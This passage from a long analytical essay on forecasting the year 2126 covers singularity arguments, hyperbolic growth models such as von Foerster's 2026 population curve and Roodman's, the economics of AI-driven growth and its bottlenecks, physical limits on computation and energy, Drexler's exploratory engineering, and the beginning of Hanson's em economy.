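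People can also use the thesis to protect a claim from refutation. In his comment for the symposium, Yudkowsky argued that the singularity would be good. He said that superintelligent beings would think of any rational objection themselves and act on it, so no human objection could count against his answer. Vinge felt drawn to this position but warned that many persuasive ideologies claim that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either is true. Yudkowsky later abandoned the position. Someone who thinks the post-singularity world is unknowable has no more reason to expect paradise than extinction.

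Vinge had suggested that people see no sign of advanced civilisations because these have become too strange to interact with. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would expand visibly through space, so an empty sky is evidence that none has arisen nearby. People can learn something from Bostrom's prediction because it could turn out to be wrong. If civilisations may be strange in any way at all, Vinge's suggestion fits an empty sky and a crowded one equally well. By 1998 Vinge himself thought that self-destruction would explain the lack of signs better than the singularity.

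Some writers still use Vinge's images without drawing his conclusion. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". He then predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He seems to have meant that there was no way back, which is closer to the physics than Vinge's use of a black hole.

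*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, rejects the strong form more openly. They call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They still continue the story past the arrival of superhuman AI, with two different endings, because they think the attempt is useful, as war games are to an army. Their method suits the weak form of the thesis, and readers can check the early chapters against events.

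## Growth equations that run to infinity or level off

Vinge used the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails. Some growth equations fail in this way at a date that a forecaster can calculate. The best known, from 1960, predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Economists have since fitted similar equations to estimates of economic output that go back thousands of years.

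### Three curves over a century

A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage every year. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is 7.2 times as large after a century, and one that grows by 3 per cent is 19 times as large. In logistic growth, the percentage falls as the quantity nears a ceiling, so the curve levels off. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the quantity.

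*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) shows that the logistic equation and an equation that runs to infinity can differ by a single sign. The population levels off if each extra person lowers the growth rate, for instance by competing for food, but in the equation it reaches infinity at a finite date if each extra person raises the rate, for instance by adding to shared knowledge.

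The usual form of the hyperbolic equation is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), with b above 0,

where x is the size of the population or economy and a is a constant. Dividing by x gives the growth rate, g = a·x^b. If b were 0, the growth rate would be constant and growth would be exponential. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever x doubles.

To find the date, it helps to follow u = x^(−b) instead of x. As x grows, u shrinks, and it reaches zero when x becomes infinite. By the chain rule,

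du/dt = −b·x^(−b−1)·dx/dt = −b·x^(−b−1)·a·x^(1+b) = −ab.

The powers of x cancel, so u falls by the same amount, ab, every year. It starts at x₀^(−b) and therefore reaches zero after

T = x₀^(−b)/(ab) = 1/(b·g₀) years,

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Growth of 2 per cent a year is 0.0198 as a continuous rate, so with b at 0.5 the equation reaches infinity after 101 years.

The table compares the curves. Each quantity starts at 1, and all but the third start by growing at 2 per cent a year.

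| Curve | After 25 years | After 50 | After 75 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Exponential, 2% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Exponential, 3% | 2.1 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic, b = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 15 | About 10,000, and infinite a year later |

After 25 years, the three curves that started at 2 per cent are still so close that ordinary booms and recessions could hide the difference. A forecaster with a short record therefore cannot choose between them by how well they fit the data, and needs either a much longer record or a reason to expect a particular kind of feedback.

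Even when there is a good reason to use a hyperbola, the date at which it reaches infinity may be meaningless. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from positive feedback, but only as an approximation for weak feedback. The feedback is strong near that date, so the approximation fails before then.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and cyberneticist at the University of Illinois, published the population forecast in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They collected 24 estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years and fitted the equation

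N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. When t reaches 2026.87, the denominator is zero. That is Friday 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, but the curve was a serious fit to the data, with a typical error of about 7 per cent.

They reasoned that fruit flies in a bottle compete for food until their numbers level off, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can overcome more of the hazards that limit its growth. An exponent of 0.99 means b is almost exactly 1, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of people. Each doubling then takes about half of the time left before the date when the equation gives an infinite population.

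The next table compares the equation's results with the actual population, using figures mostly from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Date | Equation, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| October 2026 | About 2,000 | 8.3 |

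Writers disagree about when world population departed from the forecast. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says population began to leave the curve within a few years of 1960, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident in the late 1970s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it around 1993. The mathematician Willms's conference abstract, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, finds population still above the curve in 1994.

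Most of the disagreement disappears if we separate the growth rate from the total. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.7 per cent in 1968. The actual rate peaked that year at 2.1 per cent, according to Open Philanthropy, and has since halved. From about 1980 the curve required growth above 2.1 per cent, which the population never reached. But rapid growth in the 1960s had put the population above the curve, and it stayed there until the mid-1990s. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". For more than a decade after the growth rate stopped rising, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well.

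The acceleration ended because it had come mostly from falling death rates. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, and that people were not having many more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Women also gained education, paid work and contraception. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports that the average number of births per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster described population growth correctly just as the pattern was ending.

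Biology would have stopped the population from following the curve anyway. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by 25 per cent a year. The equation's growth rate passed that limit in 2022. A forecaster in 1960 could have used this limit to show that the equation must fail before its deadline, though not that it would fail so soon.

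The date was also much less certain than von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's margin of five and a half years on either side suggested. Even if hyperbolic growth had continued, the old data could not have fixed the date to within a few years. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. Yakovenko describes a later study that fitted data up to 2000 with curves that reach infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050, each with its own exponent.

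Yakovenko's replacement for the hyperbola avoids infinity but has problems too. He finds that the hyperbola fits only the years from 1700 to 2000, and he modifies it so that the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations' current estimate of 8.3 billion is already above that peak, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. His curve fits the past three centuries closely but doesn't account for ages, births or deaths. The United Nations, which includes all three in its forecast, expects the population to grow until the 2080s.

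### Fitting the whole economy

World output followed a steeper curve than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* reports that from year 1 to 1973 output was inversely proportional to the square of the time left, which corresponds to a b of 0.5. Economists plausibly attribute this pattern to a feedback loop between population and ideas. More people produce more ideas, and each idea can raise everyone's output because one person's use of it does not stop anyone else from using it. For most of history, higher output also fed more people.

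In the blog post *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that the loop broke when population growth slowed. Economies kept getting richer, but they no longer turned the extra wealth into extra people, and therefore extra researchers, at the old rate. He suggests that AI might restore the loop by letting economies turn wealth directly into researchers.

The economist Roodman (2020) made the most careful attempt to fit the long record, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation to represent events such as an epidemic delaying the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He then fitted the equation to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, since 10,000 BCE. His preferred estimate of b is 0.55, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. With data going back a million years,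 the median is 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he uses one figure per decade or one per year after 1950.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth may destroy something it depends on, such as natural resources, and collapse. He does not believe that output will become infinite. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, gives a less extreme result from the same model, a 50 per cent chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. Standard extrapolations give about 3 per cent or less.

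In Roodman's preferred version, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹. That figure accounts only for the random shocks, not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Our extension of the solar price forecast to a century had the same false certainty.

The ancient data are weak too. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BCE, and filled the gaps between known dates before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. For thousands of years, his output series is therefore largely derived from the population series. Even so, when he raised or lowered all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, the median date only moved between 2043 and 2050.

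Recent growth is a bigger problem for the model. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, with b at 0.55, the formula for T implies that output becomes infinite about 50 years later, around 2069. For that to happen by 2047, output would have had to be growing by more than 6 per cent a year in 2019. This calculation ignores the shocks, but it suggests that output has fallen below the model's curve, as population did.

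Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain. US output per head has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, and he knows of no simple theory that explains why. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that something outside the model, such as technology, grows steadily. If he is right, a forecaster who extends 2 per cent growth to 2126 is also relying on an equation that lacks a good explanation, although it has worked for two centuries.

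Hanson (2000) avoids infinite growth by treating history as a series of exponential stages: hunting, farming and industry. Each stage grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He tentatively concluded that another stage might begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days. Even an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the change would be as disruptive as most versions of the singularity. But Hanson's base rate comes from only two transitions, and his model doesn't explain what would cause a third.

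Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns falls between Hanson's stages and the hyperbola. Its growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the curve rises faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil therefore has to date the singularity by some other threshold, such as when computers pass a given multiple of human brainpower.

### What changes if machines do the work

Tom Davidson examined the economic case for such an acceleration in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as a rise in world output of 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate, and concluded that nobody could rule it out for this century. His case depends more on what would happen if AI could replace human workers, including researchers, than on the historical curve.

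A small model shows how this works. Today an extra machine usually needs an extra worker, so a country that keeps adding machines to the same workforce gains less and less from each. Suppose instead that machines do all the work. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, and output is A·K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If people reinvest a share s of output in new machines,

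dK/dt = s·A·K.

With fixed technology, this growth is exponential, though it may be very fast. But if the machines also do research, and that research makes A rise in proportion to K^b, then dK/dt is proportional to K^(1+b) and growth is hyperbolic again. Machines now play the role of the extra people in von Foerster's equation, and building a machine takes much less time than raising a child.

Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, an objection Hanson raised to Vinge. In this model, that lowers b, but the economy still reaches infinite size at a finite date unless b falls to zero. That date can be too late to matter to a forecast for 2126. With b at 0.1 and growth starting at 3 per cent, it is about 340 years away. After a century the economy is 33 times its original size, compared with 19 times under steady 3 per cent growth. Growth explodes within the century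 only if b is large or the growth rate jumps when machines take over.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If computers and software were becoming good substitutes for everything else, people would spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these got cheaper. Capital would also take a growing share of national income, and productivity would grow faster. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that a singularity would take roughly another century.

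These tests are useful because anyone can repeat them every few years with new data, but they are slow to detect change. Nordhaus used data from before the present generation of AI systems, and a feedback that began in AI laboratories might not show up in national accounts until it was well under way. In 1960, the equivalent test would have been the birth rate, which gave better warning than total population did.

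### Bottlenecks

Many economists expect AI to raise growth much less than Davidson's argument allows, because the tasks that machines cannot do will limit total output. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work to make, and machines learn to do 90 of those hours of work instantly. People still have to do the remaining ten, so the same workforce can make at most ten times as much. If machines can do 99 of the hours, the limit is 100 times as much.

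History partly supports this objection. Machines took over most farm work and much of manufacturing after 1820, yet growth in American output per head stayed close to its long-run average. As food and manufactured goods became cheaper, people spent more of their income on things that were hard to automate, such as health care and education, and these came to dominate the economy.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (*Economic Policy*, 2025), Daron Acemoglu estimated that firms could profitably use AI for 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years and would save about 14 per cent of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of no more than 0.66 per cent over the decade. This result depends on how many tasks AI can do, which Acemoglu based on an early assessment of language models. He also left out any effect of AI on research.

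In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti measured how automation had raised American productivity and built a model in which it gradually spreads through both the production of goods and the research that produces ideas. In the model, growth speeds up slowly over the next 75 years. Output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. They attribute this to "weak links", the slowly improving human tasks that production cannot do without.

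The main reply is that a bottleneck limits the level of output, and that limit may be high. A tenfold rise in output spread over a century would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, which would be welcome but would not amount to a singularity. The same rise within 20 years would add about 12 points a year, and the prospect of slower growth afterwards would not reassure people living through it.

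Another reply is that the objection rests on the assumption that machines will remain unable to do some necessary task. Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model on past automation, which was always partial, whereas machines that matched people at everything would be a structural break. Pascual Restrepo considered that case in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He distinguished bottleneck work, which is essential for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output then grows in line with computing power. Some people may still have jobs, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

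Even this would not guarantee hyperbolic growth. In Restrepo's model, the economy grows only as fast as people or machines can add computing power, which requires factories, energy and materials. Some delays also have nothing to do with a shortage of labour. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however intelligent the researchers are, unless they find a way to do without it. Much of the dispute is therefore about which obstacles would remain once no task needed a person. We can learn little about this from past growth rates, because people have done some of the necessary work in every economy so far.

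### Ordinary uncertainty about growth

Even forecasts without an explosion are very uncertain. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (2018), Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and Nordhaus surveyed experts and compared their answers with a statistical forecast. The median expectation was that world output per head would grow by 2.1 per cent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Over a century, growth of 2.1 per cent a year would make people eight times as rich. Growth one standard deviation lower would make them 2.7 times as rich, and growth one standard deviation higher would make them 23 times as rich.

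Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson reached a similar conclusion without asking experts. They modelled output per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, using each country's record to inform the forecasts for the others. This narrowed the forecast ranges, but they were still very wide a hundred years ahead. The data are not enough to tell whether average incomes in 2126 will be three times or twenty times today's.

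Both ranges imply that explosive growth is unlikely. If output per head grew by 30 per cent a year for a single decade and by 2.1 per cent for the other 90 years, the average for the century would be 4.6 per cent, more than two standard deviations above the median in the expert survey. If the experts' uncertainty follows a normal distribution, they gave an average that high about a 1 per cent chance. Davidson's report implies a much higher chance of explosive growth, and for much longer. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each account rather than pick a growth rate in between, such as 10 per cent, because hardly anyone in either camp expects that rate to last a century.

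### Calendar years and years of progress

Output is a poor measure of how strange 2126 might be, because it includes the monetary value of new inventions but not what they are. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse measure technological progress by how long it would have taken at the old pace. They argue that AI could soon make the world's research effort grow far faster than the human research workforce ever has, which might compress a century of progress into a decade.

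If the last hundred years had happened ten times as fast, the gap between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the first atomic bombing of a city in August 1945 would have been eight months. The treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, 31 years after the discovery, which would have been about three years at the faster pace. Both the bomb and the need for the treaty would have arrived within a single term of most governments, but diplomats would not have negotiated ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about this mismatch between the speed of technology and the speed of human decisions.

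If progress ran at ten times the old rate from now until 2126, the century would contain a thousand years of progress. Forecasting 2126 would then be closer to describing the present from the Middle Ages than to what Watkins attempted in 1900. But the total depends heavily on when the faster pace begins and how long it lasts. If it begins in 2076 and continues, the century contains 550 years of progress. If it begins in 2036 and ends after ten years because researchers run into bottlenecks or physical limits, the century contains 190.

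Kurzweil made a much bolder claim of this kind in 2001, when he wrote that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumed that the rate doubles every ten years. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times and so on, up to ten at 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years of progress. The last decade contributes just over half of the total, so the estimate would be much lower if the doubling stopped a few decades early.

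A forecaster using a base rate also has to decide whether to count calendar years or years' worth of technological progress. Suppose that constitutions of a certain type fail at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year. Over 100 calendar years, 61 per cent of them survive. If new technology is what threatens them, and the century brings a thousand years' worth of progress at the usual pace, less than 1 per cent survive. If they fail mainly because new generations reject what their grandparents agreed to, calendar years are still the right measure, at least while people live and age as they do now. Forecasters cannot tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because technology has never advanced at ten times its usual pace while people lived and aged at the same rate as before.

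## Physical limits as bounds on any future technology

No economy can follow an equation to infinity, because it runs on energy and matter and can obtain only finite amounts of each. A forecaster can therefore ask what known physics would allow anyone to build, without predicting what people or machines will choose to build. The answer holds with or without a singularity, because a superintelligence would have to obey the same physical laws as a human engineer. Popper's argument about future discoveries hardly affects it, since only a discovery that changed known physics could remove the limit.

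The physicist Seth Lloyd used this method in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Nobody knows how computers will work in a hundred years, but Lloyd showed that a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light, are enough to calculate what the best possible computer could do. He added that there was "no guarantee" that anyone would reach these limits.

### Light, heat and computation

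Nothing that leaves the Earth from now on can be more than 100 light years away in 2126, and any probe report received by then must have been sent from within 50 light years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so almost all of it will still be out of reach, even if there is a singularity.

The speed of light also limits communication on Earth. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel round the surface to the far side of the planet. To a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human, as in Vinge's example, that delay would be like a 19-hour wait for a person. One of Vinge's routes to the singularity was a computer network that "wakes up". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) argues that slow responses would severely limit such a network's ability to predict and influence events.

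Heat sets another limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The information has to go somewhere, and if the computer does not keep it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

This minimum energy, though tiny, can be used to check one of the Metaculus forecasts. A professional forecaster's base case for the fastest supercomputer of 2122 was 10⁴² operations a second. If each operation erases one bit at room temperature, the machine would need at least 2.9 × 10²¹ watts, or about 16,500 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Cooling it to the temperature of deep space would cut the power needed by a factor of about 100, but that would still be far too much for a machine on Earth.

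Landauer found that only erasure must release this much heat, whereas John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid the limit in any calculation by using steps that it could also run backwards, which erase nothing. In practice it would still have to erase its errors. If one operation in a million went wrong, the 10⁴² machine would need about 2,900 terawatts (trillion watts), or 140 times the world's present energy use. The forecast is therefore possible in principle, but it requires a kind of computer that engineers have so far built only as small experimental circuits.

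Lloyd's own limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass would reach 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and in a volume of one litre it could store about 10³¹ bits. It would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

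By that estimate, the 10⁴² machine could weigh as little as 100 kilograms. Landauer's limit shows why this is misleading. A technology can be well within one physical limit and far beyond another, so a forecaster has to check all of them.

### Energy use that grows by 30 per cent a year

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at about 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 173,000 terawatts, 8,600 times as much, and the Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ terawatts.

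If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches R times its present level after ln R / ln(1 + g) years. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, the rate that some economic models give for output after an AI breakthrough, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in 35 years.

| Growth a year | Energy use after a century, compared with sunlight reaching the Earth | Years until it passes that sunlight | Years until it passes the Sun's whole output |
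|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.06% | 540 | 1,800 |
| 5% | 1.5% | 190 | 630 |
| 15% | 136 times | 65 | 220 |
| 30% | 29 million times (1.3% of the Sun's output) | 35 | 117 |

The growth rate in the first row is close to the present one. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. For energy supply to exceed the Earth's incoming sunlight by 2126, it would have to grow steadily by more than about 9.5 per cent a year.

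Waste heat would limit growth even with nuclear fusion. From Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the deuterium in the oceans could fuel 30 per cent growth for 86 years, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose more heat only by getting hotter. A simple formula in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) implies that, at this growth rate, waste heat would raise the Earth's average surface temperature by one degree Celsius after 17 years, by 10 degrees after 26, and to the boiling point of water after about 36. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they cannot collect more sunlight than reaches the Earth.

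So either growth must slow from this rate, output must grow without using more energy, or industry must leave the planet. Output has already grown faster than energy demand. Over 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold while energy demand grew six-fold, according to the Energy Institute. The International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that the economy grew by 3.1 per cent that year and energy demand by 1.3 per cent.

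If energy use kept its 75-year relation to output during an explosion, with output growing 30 per cent a year, it would exceed the sunlight reaching the Earth after 51 years instead of 35. For growth to stay on the planet for the whole century, energy use would have to rise much more slowly relative to output. Output would by then be about 250 billion times its present level, so if energy use stopped at 1 per cent of the Earth's sunlight, each joule would have to produce nearly three billion times as much value as it does now. Such a gain might be possible in computing, but is very hard to imagine in steel or transport.

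Leaving the planet only postpones the limit. A civilisation that spreads through space gains energy in proportion to the volume it occupies, so for its energy supply to grow at a rate r, its edge must move outwards at r/3 times its radius. If the supply grew by 30 per cent a year, the edge would have to move faster than light once the radius passed 11 light years.

### Karnofsky on 2 per cent growth

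Even ordinary economic growth eventually reaches a physical limit. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* calculates that 2 per cent growth for another 8,200 years would make the economy 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier calculation by Hanson, in which an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years.

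Karnofsky concludes that growth of a few per cent a year is a temporary phase, which will end in stagnation, explosion or collapse. Some readers objected that people can go on creating value without using more material. He replied that he could imagine this, but only if life changed far more than it has in all of history. In a forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, he accepted that his economies-per-atom test is an intuitive judgement and that better estimates of the limit would help. David Manheim, who had written a paper on the question with Anders Sandberg, argued in the same discussion that more fundamental limits apply. Their paper extends the argument from economic output to value in general, because a finite physical being can distinguish only a finite number of outcomes.

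Karnofsky's calculation shows that steady growth cannot continue forever, but it is of very little use for forecasting the next hundred years. After a century of 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would be only seven times as large as it is now. If this period of growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be just over 1 per cent. Karnofsky's case for explosive growth soon depends on other evidence, mainly the acceleration of growth over thousands of years and what AI might do.

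The calculation is more informative about what follows an explosion. Karnofsky estimates that an economy could keep doubling every month for at most 20 years. If its energy use also doubled every month, that use would exceed the Sun's total output in less than four years. So anyone who expects growth that fast to begin before 2100 should expect it to end by 2126.

### Drexler's exploratory engineering

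These limits are upper bounds that engineers may never approach. The American engineer Eric Drexler developed exploratory engineering to find out how far they could get. The method uses established physics to work out how a machine would perform, even though nobody can yet make its parts. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) presents the results as lower bounds, because if a design would work, later engineers will be able to do at least as well. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes Drexler describing his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". His model for this work is Tsiolkovsky, who understood the physics of rockets but lacked the metalworking to build one.

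Drexler applied the method to molecular machines, most fully in *Nanosystems* (1992). He designed gears, bearings and computers in which the position of every atom is specified. The Oxford Martin School, which hosted his later work, describes the goal as a desktop factory in which trillions of tiny mechanical devices assemble products from molecules.

Nobody has built such a factory in the 34 years since. Three chemists won the Nobel Prize in 2016 for making molecules that rotate or move on command, but these molecules do not manufacture products to a plan. In a 2011 lecture, reported in the Oxford Martin School's *The next technological revolution?* (2011), Drexler still argued that the technology was viable. Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether it is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

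This record does not refute Drexler, because his method gives no dates and rockets took 54 years to reach orbit, but it is hard to say how long a delay would count against him. The comparison with rockets also favors Drexler. Tsiolkovsky's equation has four quantities, and small rockets had been flying for centuries, whereas a molecular factory needs a huge number of untried parts to work together. Calculations about the finished factory also leave out how to build the first one. Living cells show that molecular machines can make complex products, but cells use soft parts in water, while Drexler's designs are mostly stiff and dry. Exploratory engineering therefore provides good evidence about simple devices but much weaker evidence about complicated ones.

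### Technological maturity

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured more generally that unless research effectively stops, civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He called this the technological completion conjecture, and reasoned that as general knowledge and tools improve, even a neglected technology becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

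According to Bostrom, the conjecture could be false if some technology is physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or if nobody ever develops it even though they could. In the 1950s, for example, American engineers began designing a spacecraft propelled by small nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space, and the project soon ended. This is only a partial counterexample, because another kind of engine may one day provide the same capability.

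If the conjecture is true and research continues, civilisation will eventually reach technological maturity. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) proposes measuring how far a civilisation is from this point by comparing the energy it uses for an operation with the physical minimum. A mature civilisation's capabilities might be easier to forecast than those of 2126, because they would no longer depend on the order in which people invented things. However, Bostrom points out that a civilisation may not use every capability it has.

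Anders Sandberg has tried to work out what such a civilisation could do. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the distant future of the universe, lists his 2000 study of how heat and signal delays would constrain computers as large as planets. In 2013 he and Stuart Armstrong estimated that machines could take Mercury apart within a few decades and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. If they are right, physics does not rule out capturing 1 per cent of the Sun's output by 2126. But their estimate assumes automated factories that build more factories from raw rock, which is exploratory engineering with even more untested parts than Drexler's.

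The conjecture does not include a date, so it does not show that maturity will come within a century. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) assumes that an intelligence explosion would bring full mastery of physics in a short time. This simplification is reasonable in a model of whole galaxies, where a delay of a thousand years hardly matters, but the same assumption would determine the forecast for 2126.

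Researchers also disagree about whether civilisations head towards the limits. Edge's *Drexler's Law* quotes Drexler's view that "physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law". *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests that technology may level off at a fairly mundane stage. It points out that energy use per head in the United States has fallen since 1979, so a stable population might have no strong reason to use much more energy. One rich country is weak evidence, particularly as world energy use reached a record in 2025.

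### Kelvin's mistake

Physicists have been wrong about limits before. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years. The true figure is about 4.6 billion. He thought the Sun's heat came from contraction under gravity, since nobody yet knew about nuclear energy.

Kelvin's list of energy sources was incomplete, but the law he relied on, conservation of energy, still holds. Limits that follow from a general law are therefore more reliable than limits that depend on a list of known resources. A new energy source could make the deuterium calculation irrelevant, but its waste heat would still warm the planet.

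General laws could fail too. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* notes that experiments have explored only a limited range of energies, though no known method can send information faster than light. New theories also tend to preserve the predictions of old theories that experiments had confirmed, as Einstein's theory agrees with Newton's at low speeds. A forecaster should assign a small probability to new physics, but most of the uncertainty about 2126 comes from other sources.

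A more serious weakness is that the limits are so far away. A laptop in 2000 performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second, 40 powers of ten below Lloyd's maximum. Lloyd calculated that closing the gap would take 250 years of Moore's law, which he thought highly unlikely to last that long. The limits on intelligence are less clear. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) accepts that the physical limits on machines are probably much higher than those on brains, but suggests that intelligence may have other limits, which could be closer to the human level.

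A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the world's present energy use could power a trillion machines as efficient as a brain, or more than a hundred for every living person. Known physics allows that many machines to exist in 2126, but it doesn't imply that any will.

### Using the limits in a forecast for 2126

If there is no singularity, physical limits add very little to a forecast. Energy use that kept growing at 1.7 per cent a year would reach about 110 terawatts in 2126, far below any of the limits, so a forecaster would learn more from trends in population and income.

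The limits are more useful for checking forecasts of explosive growth. A forecast that output will grow by 30 per cent a year for most of the century must also include a very large industry in space or an economy that gets vastly more value from each joule. If it includes neither, it is inconsistent, and we can show this without knowing what a superintelligence would want.

With or without a singularity, if people still live across most of the Earth's surface in 2126, in a climate they can tolerate, waste heat cannot have warmed the surface by as much as 10 degrees. Energy use on Earth, apart from solar power, must then be below about 18,000 terawatts, or 900 times the present level. Machines might not need a tolerable climate, and whether they would preserve one for people depends on their goals.

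## Predicting behaviour from competition, goals and lasting institutions

Physical limits leave open what people or machines will choose to do. Some researchers try to predict those choices without foreseeing any particular invention. They ask what competition would force everyone to do, what almost any goal would require, or which institutions are likely to last.

### From cheap copies to low wages

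In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. He calls the result an em, short for emulation. An em has the same mental habits as the original person, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it exactly. Hanson then applies standard economics, physics and psychology to a world in which ems are cheap.

His argument about wages shows how the method works. Suppose human accountants earn $30 an hour and an em of a good accountant costs $2 an hour to run. At first, each extra copy brings in $28 an hour more than it costs, so employers make more copies. This lowers the price of accountancy, and employers stop only when the wage has fallen to about $2 an hour and another copy would no longer cover the cost of its hardware.

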